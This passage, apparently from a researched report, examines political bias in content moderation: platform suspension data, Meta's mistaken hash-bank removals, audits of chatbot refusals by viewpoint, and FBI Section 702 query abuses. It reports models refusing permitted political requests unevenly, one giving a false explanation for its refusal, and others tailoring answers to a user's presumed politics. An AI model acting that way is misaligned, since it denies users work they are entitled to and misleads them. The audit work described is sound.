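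The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Fact-checkers might have rated conservative sites unfairly, so the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, with much the same result.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out bias. The study also can't establish why Twitter suspended a particular account, because linking to an unreliable site doesn't necessarily break a platform's rules. But it undermines the argument that suspending one side four times as often proves Twitter was biased.

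*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found a similar difference without relying on fact-checkers or researchers to judge the posts. It used data from Community Notes, a program in which users of X (formerly Twitter) propose corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 13,658 notes rated helpful were on posts by Republicans and 5,911 were on posts by Democrats.

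Republicans' posts accounted for 60% of the proposed notes and 70% of the helpful ones. Posting volume does not explain the difference, since Democrats were the larger group in a separate random sample of posts. Democratic users might have proposed more notes about their opponents, but if that were the explanation, one would expect Republicans' share to fall, rather than rise, once users from both sides had voted.

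This is a strong defense of unequal penalties where violations are common, but a much weaker one where they are rare, because most flags are then mistakes. Suppose that of the 1,000 requests from influence operations, 800 support one camp and 200 support the other. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate for both camps would flag about 25,700 requests from the first camp and 25,200 from the second. A fourfold difference in violations would produce only a 2% difference in flags.

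So if one camp received 50% more flags than the other, unequal rule-breaking could not explain the difference. But if investigators reviewed the flags and removed every mistake, they would ban about four times as many operators from the first camp, and that would not be evidence of bias.

Honest people on one side may also behave more like operators. For example, a union's members might all submit the same template letter while its opponents write their own. The table lists measurements that help distinguish these explanations.

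| Measurement | Classifier reacts to the viewpoint | One side breaks the rule more often | One side's honest users resemble operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans after careful investigation | May be similar | Differ | May be similar |
| False positive rates | Differ | Similar | Differ |
| Scores for the same request with the viewpoint reversed | Differ | Similar | Similar |

To measure false positive rates, someone first has to decide which requests are innocent. If the company's own investigators do this, they may repeat the classifier's bias, so the company should use reviewers with different politics and hide the classifier's score from them. It would also need about 20,000 innocent requests from each political camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.4% and 0.6% at the usual level of statistical significance.

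Testers usually need fewer examples if they compare two versions of the same request. Wang and Song did this with 421 sentence templates, changing only the group that each sentence mentioned. In their initial results, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test contained such sentences for only some groups. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group mentioned, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points.

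Another difference remained. A model called Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It often classified them as only personal dislike instead. All four models had scored above 95% on the overall test, so those scores did not reveal this problem.

A company could adapt the method by having its classifier score ten comments saying that data centers raise electricity bills and ten otherwise identical comments saying that they lower them. However, some political claims have no exact opposite, and testing single sentences will miss any bias in how investigators treat an account's history.

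### How one mistake spreads

Classifiers assess each case anew, but platforms also use hashes, like those in the shared database that worried Citron, to find copies of material that someone has already judged. Hash matching is fast and cheap, but it repeats any mistake in the original judgment for every copy it finds.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts and can overturn them, describes an example in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, based on the national police crest, of three officers beating a person on the ground.

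Sixteen months later, Meta removed the post because the cartoon matched an image that a human reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank of material about criminal organizations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, so the safeguard either failed or did not work as Meta described.

The user appealed and lost. Meta now said the cartoon broke its rule against violence and incitement, which was also wrong. The post, which criticized the police, had received only three views and no complaints when Meta's system removed it.

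Meta had removed other copies too. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then restored the remaining posts and reversed the associated penalties.

Meta told the Board how many posts the mistake affected but would not let it publish the figure, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. CDT (2022), a comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that Meta had published little about the bank. It was unclear whether the bank also included hashes from the database that several companies share.

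The Board recommended that Meta reassess images after many successful appeals, set time limits for removing mistaken entries, and publish error rates for each policy. Meta partly accepted the recommendation on reassessment in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker," which suspends matching for an item after a few successful appeals. Some banks already identified items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta could also move harmless images to an "ignore" bank, which protects every copy from the same mistake.

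Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying the figures could be confusing without context because other parts of the system might later correct an error. That is possible, but in the Colombian case the later safeguards also failed. In a later case about the same policy on dangerous organizations, the Oversight Board wrote that mistaken removals seemed "all too frequent." Meta had refused a recommendation to evaluate its automated enforcement of that policy.

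An AI company could make the same mistake with text. Suppose an investigator finds "My bill doubled last year" in a foreign operation's comments and adds it to a list of known propaganda. Every retiree who writes that sentence would then match the list. The company can reduce this risk by recording who added each entry and why, requiring evidence beyond the wording, and giving entries an expiration date.

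### What appeals reveal and miss

Appeals are a good way to detect errors when many people challenge the same decision. In the Colombian case, users won 98% of their appeals, and because the posts contained the same image, Meta could have corrected the rest by fixing one entry. Five users lost their appeals, which suggests that even a second human review doesn't always catch an obvious error.

Appeals are much less reliable for comparing political camps, because one camp's users may appeal more often than the other's. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20,000 requests from one camp and 30,000 from the other. If users appeal 10% of the wrongful flags in the first camp and 5% in the second, and win every appeal, the company will count 2,000 mistakes against the first camp and 1,500 against the second. The classifier would appear to treat the first camp worse, even though it wrongly flagged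 more requests from the second.

Many people never appeal because they don't know what happened, and OpenAI, for one, does not promise to notify them. When a chatbot blocks a request, the user may rephrase it or give up. If investigators examine someone but take no action, that person has nothing to appeal.

A company can also close an appeal without reading it. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image to Meta as pornography. Meta's system automatically closed both the report, after 48 hours without review, and the user's later appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board took up the case. If a company counts such appeals as unsuccessful, the appeal success rate will make its original decisions look better than they were.

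To find the errors that nobody appeals, a company has to check random samples of its decisions. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), human annotators examined posts on Bluesky, a social media platform. They judged some of the labeled posts to be safe, including film stills and body art that resembled self-harm. They also identified 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labeled only 6. The sample is small, but appeals could not have revealed the other 21, because Bluesky had taken no action against them.

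For influence operations, reviewing a random sample finds wrongly flagged people much more easily than missed operators. In the example of 10 million requests, a random sample of 100 flags would contain about 98 mistakes. But the classifier also missed 100 requests from operations, scattered among more than 9.9 million that it did not flag, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one. The company will therefore have to estimate recall mainly from operations it has already discovered, and a new operation that behaves differently may be much harder to catch.

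## Testing refusals for differences between viewpoints

If a chatbot declines to write a retiree's complaint about electricity bills, the retiree doesn't know whether it would have written the opposite message for a neighbor. An auditor can find out by sending both requests and comparing the answers, a method called a paired-prompt audit.

### Designing the audit

The two prompts in a pair should differ only in the viewpoint they express or the target they criticize. An audit of safeguards against influence operations needs some pairs that a model should plainly accept, some that it should plainly refuse, and some in between.

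| Request, sent once for each side of the data center debate | Fair result |
|---|---|
| A letter to the editor about electricity bills | Help both sides |
| Ten comments in ten voices, with no stated purpose | Treat both sides alike |
| Ten comments for fake accounts posing as Ohio residents | Refuse both sides |

The ambiguous requests are the most revealing, because a model that associates one opinion with propaganda may refuse that side more often.

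*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes another check, removing the political content from a refused prompt and sending it again. If the model then complies, the politics probably caused the refusal. This works better for a satirical poem than for a request for fake voters, because removing the election from that request changes what the user is asking for.

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so auditors should send each prompt several times. However, five answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of five prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 answers from sending 300 prompts five times each provide only as much information as 500 independent answers.

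Detecting a small difference in refusal rates requires many prompts. Suppose a model refuses 3% of one side's requests and 5% of the other's. An auditor needs about 1,500 independent prompts per side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 per side, the chance is only about one in four. Pairing equivalent prompts from the two sides can reduce the number needed if the same topics trigger refusals on both sides. If the model in this example refuses both versions in 2.5% of pairs, about 590 pairs are enough.

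The auditor also has to define a refusal. A model can avoid a request without saying no, for instance by writing a neutral summary when asked for a critical flyer. If the audit counts only explicit refusals, a model that does this to only one side will look fair. At least two people should label a sample of the answers without seeing each other's decisions or the name of the model.

The company should rerun the same prompts whenever it changes the model, its standing instructions or the usage policy. It can publish most of the prompts so that outsiders can repeat the test, but an independent auditor should keep some secret, since a company could train its model to do well on prompts it has seen.

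### The Oversight Board's study

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used much of this procedure to test whether models protect some governments from criticism. In March 2026 the Board's researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The requests concerned ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole. They sent every prompt five times, which produced 13,524 responses and 476 technical failures.

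Of the seven requests, two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or depict violence. The researchers counted evasive answers as refusals, including limericks that contained nothing negative about their target. Software labeled the responses. Two people independently reviewed each of 390 examples without seeing the software's labels, which matched the reviewers' final judgments 97% of the time.

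Models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. They refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups. For violent material, they refused 94% of requests about the permissive jurisdictions and 92% of those about the restrictive ones.

Some models contributed much more to the overall gap than others. The table gives the rates the Board reported on critical material for eight of the ten models.

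| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The study's text and one of its tables attribute some Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI results to different models, so the rankings are less certain than the overall result.

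Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III all five times it was asked for each. It refused all five requests for each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king. Its refusal to criticize Turkey's president included the false claim that the restriction applied "to any political figure, regardless of country." The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable, but a user who sees only one answer cannot check it.

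Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan's own speech laws can't explain the difference, because Taiwan does not punish such criticism.

The Board points out that people in Brisbane can lawfully protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but may get less help from a chatbot than people protesting against their own government. This is a serious concern for free countries, because a foreign restriction could limit what their residents write even if no official contacts a company. The researchers sent their prompts from an Australian internet address, mostly to computers in the United States.

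However, the test did not quite reproduce the Brisbane case. The flyer prompt set the protest in the country whose government was being criticized, and models may have refused partly because a protester in Riyadh could be arrested. Many of their answers mentioned safety. That concern applies less to limericks, which the models also refused more often for restrictive countries.

The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way, but it lists biased training data, later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who led the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking could explain many of the effects. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that American models gave different answers about China in English and Chinese. The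 study attributed the difference to training text shaped by governments but found no evidence that governments had deliberately targeted chatbots.

The 13,524 responses also came from few distinct prompts. Each group had only 40 prompts for critical material, made from two templates, five jurisdictions and four targets. After adjusting for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 27. The researchers wrote the prompts only in English and used the models directly, with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, so people using ordinary chat apps may get different results. The models are also old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and Anthropic has since released several successors.

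Above all, the study compared governments in different countries, so it can't reveal bias between domestic parties. It tested whether models would criticize Trump, but not whether they would criticize a leading Democrat as readily. Whether a model writes or refuses flyers about Xi doesn't show whether it treats Republicans and Democrats equally.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' responses across domestic viewpoints. The company tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks included writing essays, stories and jokes, and assessing evidence. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

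The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic also measured refusal rates, which were lowest for Grok 4, at almost zero, and highest for Llama 4, at 9%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

Anthropic was using its own model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade its competitors' models, so it checked some results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. However, two models can agree because they share a bias, and they can also apply the same rubric differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what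 the user had asked.

The Oversight Board and Anthropic tested the same versions of Claude, and the Board found much higher refusal rates. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests and Opus 4.1 refused 5%. In the Board's test, Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for critical material even about permissive jurisdictions, and Opus 4.1 refused about half. Both results can be right, because Anthropic mostly asked for arguments and analysis, while the Board asked for flyers and satire aimed at particular leaders and institutions. Anthropic had also trained Claude to avoid rhetoric that people could use for "political ads or propaganda," which may have made it more likely to refuse to write flyers. A low refusal rate on one kind of political request is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another kind.

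Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models, and in April 2026 it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also sent them 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600. With so few mistakes, neither model can have treated the parties very differently on these prompts, but harder prompts might reveal a difference.

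In simulated conversations with people running influence operations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic did not break these results down by the operation's viewpoint, although that comparison would be the most direct test of whether the safeguard favors a side.

Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again evaluates political bias. The company has also asked three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression.

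OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer for unjustified refusals, one-sided coverage, personal political opinions, language that amplified the user's slant and language that dismissed the user's view. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias.

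OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected their objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. Political refusals were rare.

These prompts are realistic but not closely matched. One charged liberal prompt is about why the country funds "racist border militarization," while its conservative counterpart is about why the country doesn't use the military at the border. A model might answer them differently because they are different questions.

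OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT users are not asking about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

### Outside tests and hidden differences

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), from the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley, reran Anthropic's test on newer models. They largely confirmed the high scores for three companies but found a much lower score for xAI's Grok.

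| Company | Anthropic, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |

The two columns use different graders, and Anthropic gave some models their companies' standing instructions. So the new models may not fully explain the drop for Grok or the difference between this 90% for Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's own 95%.

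Phan and colleagues also built a stricter test of tone and framing. They asked models to praise or criticize matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had GPT-5.5 check the answers for 38 techniques that can slant them, such as cherry-picking. GPT-5.5's own answers scored 38% for consistency, and none of the companies' models scored above 47.4%.

In one example, GPT-5.5 attacked Christianity at length, listing ten categories of harm. When the researchers made the same request about Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. A simple count of refusals might record both responses as answers.

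The Oversight Board's opinion questions have the same problem. Models refused equally often for countries with permissive and restrictive governments, but when they answered, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments. They were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. More than half of the explanations for that second answer mentioned risk, so many of these answers may have reflected concern for protesters' safety rather than approval of the government, but they still advised users against protesting.

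Overall refusal rates can also mislead because a model that refuses less often may be less consistent between viewpoints. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models with paired prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 21.1% of the prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B refused 10.6%. But Qwen refused exactly one prompt in 12.2% of pairs, compared with 3.8% for OpenAI's model. One-sided refusals may cancel out if they affect both sides equally, so an auditor should report which side the model refused as well as how many pairs differed.

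The user's identity may also matter. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed randomly assigned opinions before asking a question. In the conversations about abortion, the user asked whether it should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

GPT-5.5 took a position more than 90% of the time and leaned toward the user's view. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position in all 900 answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

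Timoneda counts a balanced answer as a refusal if the model does not endorse a view. Anthropic wants Claude to give such answers on contested questions, so most of what Timoneda calls refusals would count as good behavior in Anthropic's test. The difference between users is harder to defend under either definition, since a person's politics should not determine whether they get a direct answer. But the evidence for this difference is limited, because the 35% represents 48 answers from at most 50 conversations, and answers within a conversation tend to be similar.

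Leaving out the user's politics does not make a test neutral, because the model may still infer them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts. When asked which answer the questioner wanted, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time. Part of the apparent lean may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to a researcher they presume is liberal. An audit should vary the user's politics as well as the request's viewpoint.

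### Tracking changes over time

A single audit can miss a change that comes a month later. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built to repeat the same test every two weeks. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on 421 topics and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. They also ran the passages through OpenAI's separate moderation classifier. Wikipedia's style is fairly neutral, so a refusal is more likely a reaction to the topic than to abusive language.

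Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But the researchers found other changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1's refusals of passages about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion medication in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail it. DeepSeek's response to text about Taiwan changed between February and April.

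The dates alone don't establish that the Texas bill influenced OpenAI, and Dai and colleagues present such findings as leads for further investigation. Some apparent changes will also be due to chance. The passages fall into 52 categories, with an average of 60 each, so at a refusal rate of 3% a typical category has only about two refusals. Testing all 52 for a change at the 5% significance level should produce two or three false alarms each time. Researchers can filter out most of these by retesting the categories that appear to have changed with new passages.

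Asking a model to repeat an encyclopedia article is also an unusual request. A model might repeat a passage on abortion medication and still refuse to write a letter defending it. An AI company could use the same schedule with more realistic prompts. Unlike outsiders, it knows exactly when it changes a model or a filter, so it could run the test immediately before and after each change.

Average scores can also hide changes over time. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer model had stopped adapting its answers on abortion to liberal users but still adapted them to conservatives. The average position stayed about the same.

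### Choosing a standard of neutrality

GPT-5.5 scored 90% on one test of political consistency and 38% on another. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias," and the US government's demand for "ideologically neutral" AI does not specify how to measure neutrality.

The standards can conflict. A model can treat both sides equally by refusing every political request, which helps nobody, or by writing whatever partisan essay a user wants, which may flatter everyone. Phan and colleagues found that Anthropic's standing instructions on even-handedness made Claude's tone more consistent but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

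They had more success with training. Rewarding both balance and helpfulness on about 1,000 prompts raised a small Qwen model's score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. This suggests that companies can reduce these differences without simply making their models refuse more. But the researchers defined balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one, both written by another AI model. If one answer was more extreme than the other, the midpoint would lean toward that side.

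Equal treatment also has to allow for facts. If two users each want a persuasive letter about data centers, one arguing that the centers raise electricity bills and the other that they lower them, the model should help both equally well. If the users ask what happened to bills in Ohio, it should give both the same answer, even if that answer favors one side. Five of the six systems that Timoneda tested kept the same position on climate change whatever the user believed, and an audit that penalized them for this would reward inaccuracy.

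A company should therefore say which standard each test applies before running it, and keep that standard when comparing models. Otherwise it could improve its score by changing the definition of bias.

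## Limiting what is kept, searched and passed on

Auditors can test refusals with invented prompts, but investigating an influence operation requires reading real conversations, many of them from people who did nothing wrong. A company therefore needs rules for how long it keeps those conversations, who can search them and who else can see them.

American intelligence agencies have worked under minimization rules since Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, partly in response to programs like MINARET. These rules set binding limits on acquiring, keeping, using and sharing information about people who were not the target. The most useful example is Section 702, which Congress added in 2008. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate warrant for each person.

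### What happens to one email

Suppose the Ohio retiree emails an engineer in Shanghai to ask how data centers affect electricity prices in China. The engineer also advises the Chinese government, and the NSA is collecting the engineer's email.

To do this under Section 702, the NSA must reasonably believe that the engineer is abroad and is not a "U.S. person," which mainly means a citizen or lawful permanent resident. It must also expect the account to provide intelligence on an approved subject, such as foreign governments or terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the subjects and procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

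The NSA may not target the retiree, or target the engineer as a pretext for reading the retiree's email. But it still obtains the retiree's message because the engineer received it, which is called incidental collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) explains that the government gets only the messages an American exchanged with the target, not the rest of the American's mail. Until 2017 the NSA also collected some messages between other people that mentioned a target. Congress banned that practice outright in 2024.

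The FBI receives raw messages only if the target is relevant to an open national security investigation, which was true of about 3% of targets in 2025. Suppose the engineer is one of them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) notes that the FBI generally has to delete unreviewed messages five years after the court's certification expires. A certification lasts up to a year, so the FBI could keep the retiree's unreviewed email for almost six years. If an analyst decides that it contains foreign intelligence, the FBI can keep it indefinitely.

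In the meantime, an FBI agent could find the email by searching for the retiree's name or address. A search of data the government already holds is called a query. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to avoid bringing up other material. Wanting to know who opposes data centers would not justify the search.

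An analyst who writes a report about the engineer would normally mask the retiree's identity by writing something like "a U.S. person." The analyst may include the name only if readers need it to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. They wouldn't need it in a report that Chinese officials are studying American electricity prices, but they would if the engineer were trying to recruit the retiree as a spy.

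The agencies may also give law enforcement evidence of a crime, even one unrelated to foreign intelligence. A retiree who admitted to tax fraud in the email could therefore be investigated because of whom they wrote to.

### Searches for donors and protesters

The retiree's protection depends mostly on what officials do once they have the email, and the FBI repeatedly broke the rules at that stage. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for the communications of members of Congress, journalists, protesters "across the political spectrum" and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

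The surveillance court described the donor search in an April 2022 opinion. An FBI analyst had searched for the donors in a single batch, explaining that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. The analyst may have had good reason to search for those eight, but the batch included about 2,400 donors for each of them.

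The same opinion described a search for 133 people whom police had arrested during the protests of mid-2020. The FBI wanted to know whether it held any terrorism-related information about them, though it knew of no specific connection to terrorism. FBI staff also improperly searched for people in connection with the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* quotes senior officials who blamed "confusion among the workforce." Confusion is a more plausible explanation than a partisan plan, since the searches affected people on both the left and the right. But an agent who searches for everyone on a donor list is still selecting people by their politics.

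The FBI's software made such mistakes easy. Agents searched several databases at once and had to opt out of Section 702 data if they had no good reason to include it. In summer 2021 the FBI required them to opt in instead. Searches for Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second. But the new default explains only part of the drop, because one user had run most of the earlier searches in a few huge batches to find potential American victims of Russian hackers.

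In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote many of the FBI's newer policies into law. Before searching the collected data for an American, an agent must write down the justification and get approval from a supervisor or attorney. A search for a politician or journalist needs approval from the FBI's deputy director. The Justice Department must audit every search that the FBI identifies as concerning an American. Congress also banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

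| Year, ending in November | Search terms for Americans that the FBI reported using |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported the latest increase, citing an FBI letter to Congress. Part of the increase may have come from court cases. Searches solely for evidence of a crime rose from 114 to 1,081, and the law still allows these searches for purposes such as disclosing evidence to defendants.

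Searches involving political, media and religious figures or groups rose from 227 to 839, faster than the total. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the likely reasons were operational need and greater familiarity with the rules, but that it had not formally studied the increase. The FBI should do so, because these searches are the most likely to affect political speech.

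Reported compliance is high. In the year after the reforms, 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules, and a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, puts the figure at 98.9%. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (October 2025) concluded that the widespread violations of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped. But Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) noted that the inspector general had examined only one year and could not say the problems were "entirely in the past."

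A low overall failure rate can also conceal a high rate in one office. In March 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed audits of 19,364 searches in 17 FBI divisions, covering both Americans and foreigners. Of these searches, 171 (0.9%) failed the standard, but one division accounted for 46 of the failures in 396 searches, a rate of about 12%.

The fall in searches may have gone too far. Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline were discouraging agents from running legitimate searches. They had also heard that some staff were reading through the data by hand instead. That would be counterproductive, because someone reading by hand may see more innocent people's messages than a narrow search would return.

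### The filter that agents did not have to log

From 2014, one of the FBI's main systems for FISA data included a "participants filter." After running a search, an agent could open a menu of the people in the results, see how often each appeared, and choose one person's communications to read.

An agent who had lawfully searched for the Shanghai engineer could therefore click on the Ohio retiree and bring up their correspondence. After the 2024 reforms, typing the retiree's address into the search box required a written reason, approval and a record, but clicking on it in the menu required none of these, because the FBI regarded clicking as sorting results it already had.

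Justice Department reviewers identified the problem while auditing a field office in August 2024, and the court ordered the government to report on it. In February 2025 the department concluded that each use of the filter ran a new search, with the chosen person's account as the search term, rather than merely sorting results. The FBI switched the filter off that month. It later rebuilt the filter so that each use triggered the normal prompts and left a record, and then switched it back on.

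Nobody knows how often agents used the filter. The Justice Department found no evidence that they used it for improper searches, and thought most uses, though not necessarily all, would have met the standard. The oversight board's staff considered the privacy risk minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, likewise described it as a way to narrow a search.

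The Brennan Center drew the harsher conclusion that neither the fall in 2024 nor the improvement in compliance can be taken at face value, because the FBI's figures left out these searches. Suppose the FBI recorded 5,000 searches, of which 99% followed the rules, while agents ran another 5,000 through the filter, of which 90% would have followed them. The FBI would report 99% compliance, but the true figure would be 94.5%.

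The filter probably seldom revealed new messages, as its defenders say, but the query rules also limit when an agent may single out an American. A search for the engineer might return ten thousand messages from three hundred people, and the agent might never notice the retiree. The menu let the agent focus the search on the retiree without giving a reason.

In March 2025, the court approved Section 702 collection for another year in the same opinion that described the filter. It ruled again on March 17, 2026, in an opinion that is still secret. According to the Brennan Center's summary of press reports, the court found that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The Daily Caller News Foundation cited a New York Times report that the ruling bars agencies from using filters to examine particular people who were in contact with foreigners.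 The court nonetheless approved another year of surveillance, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io article based on WIRED's reporting.

If these reports are right, the FBI's count of 7,413 searches for 2025 is also incomplete. The oversight board, which had only one member left, published a favorable staff report two weeks after the ruling, but that report assessed the procedures the court had approved in 2025.

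Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has read the opinion, told colleagues in June that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden (2026)). The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration to publish it by May 15. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the legal deadline had also passed, in September. In October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Until the administration publishes the opinion, outsiders cannot tell whether agents used the filters to spy on people improperly or the software failed to record legitimate searches.

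### The lapse and the warrant dispute

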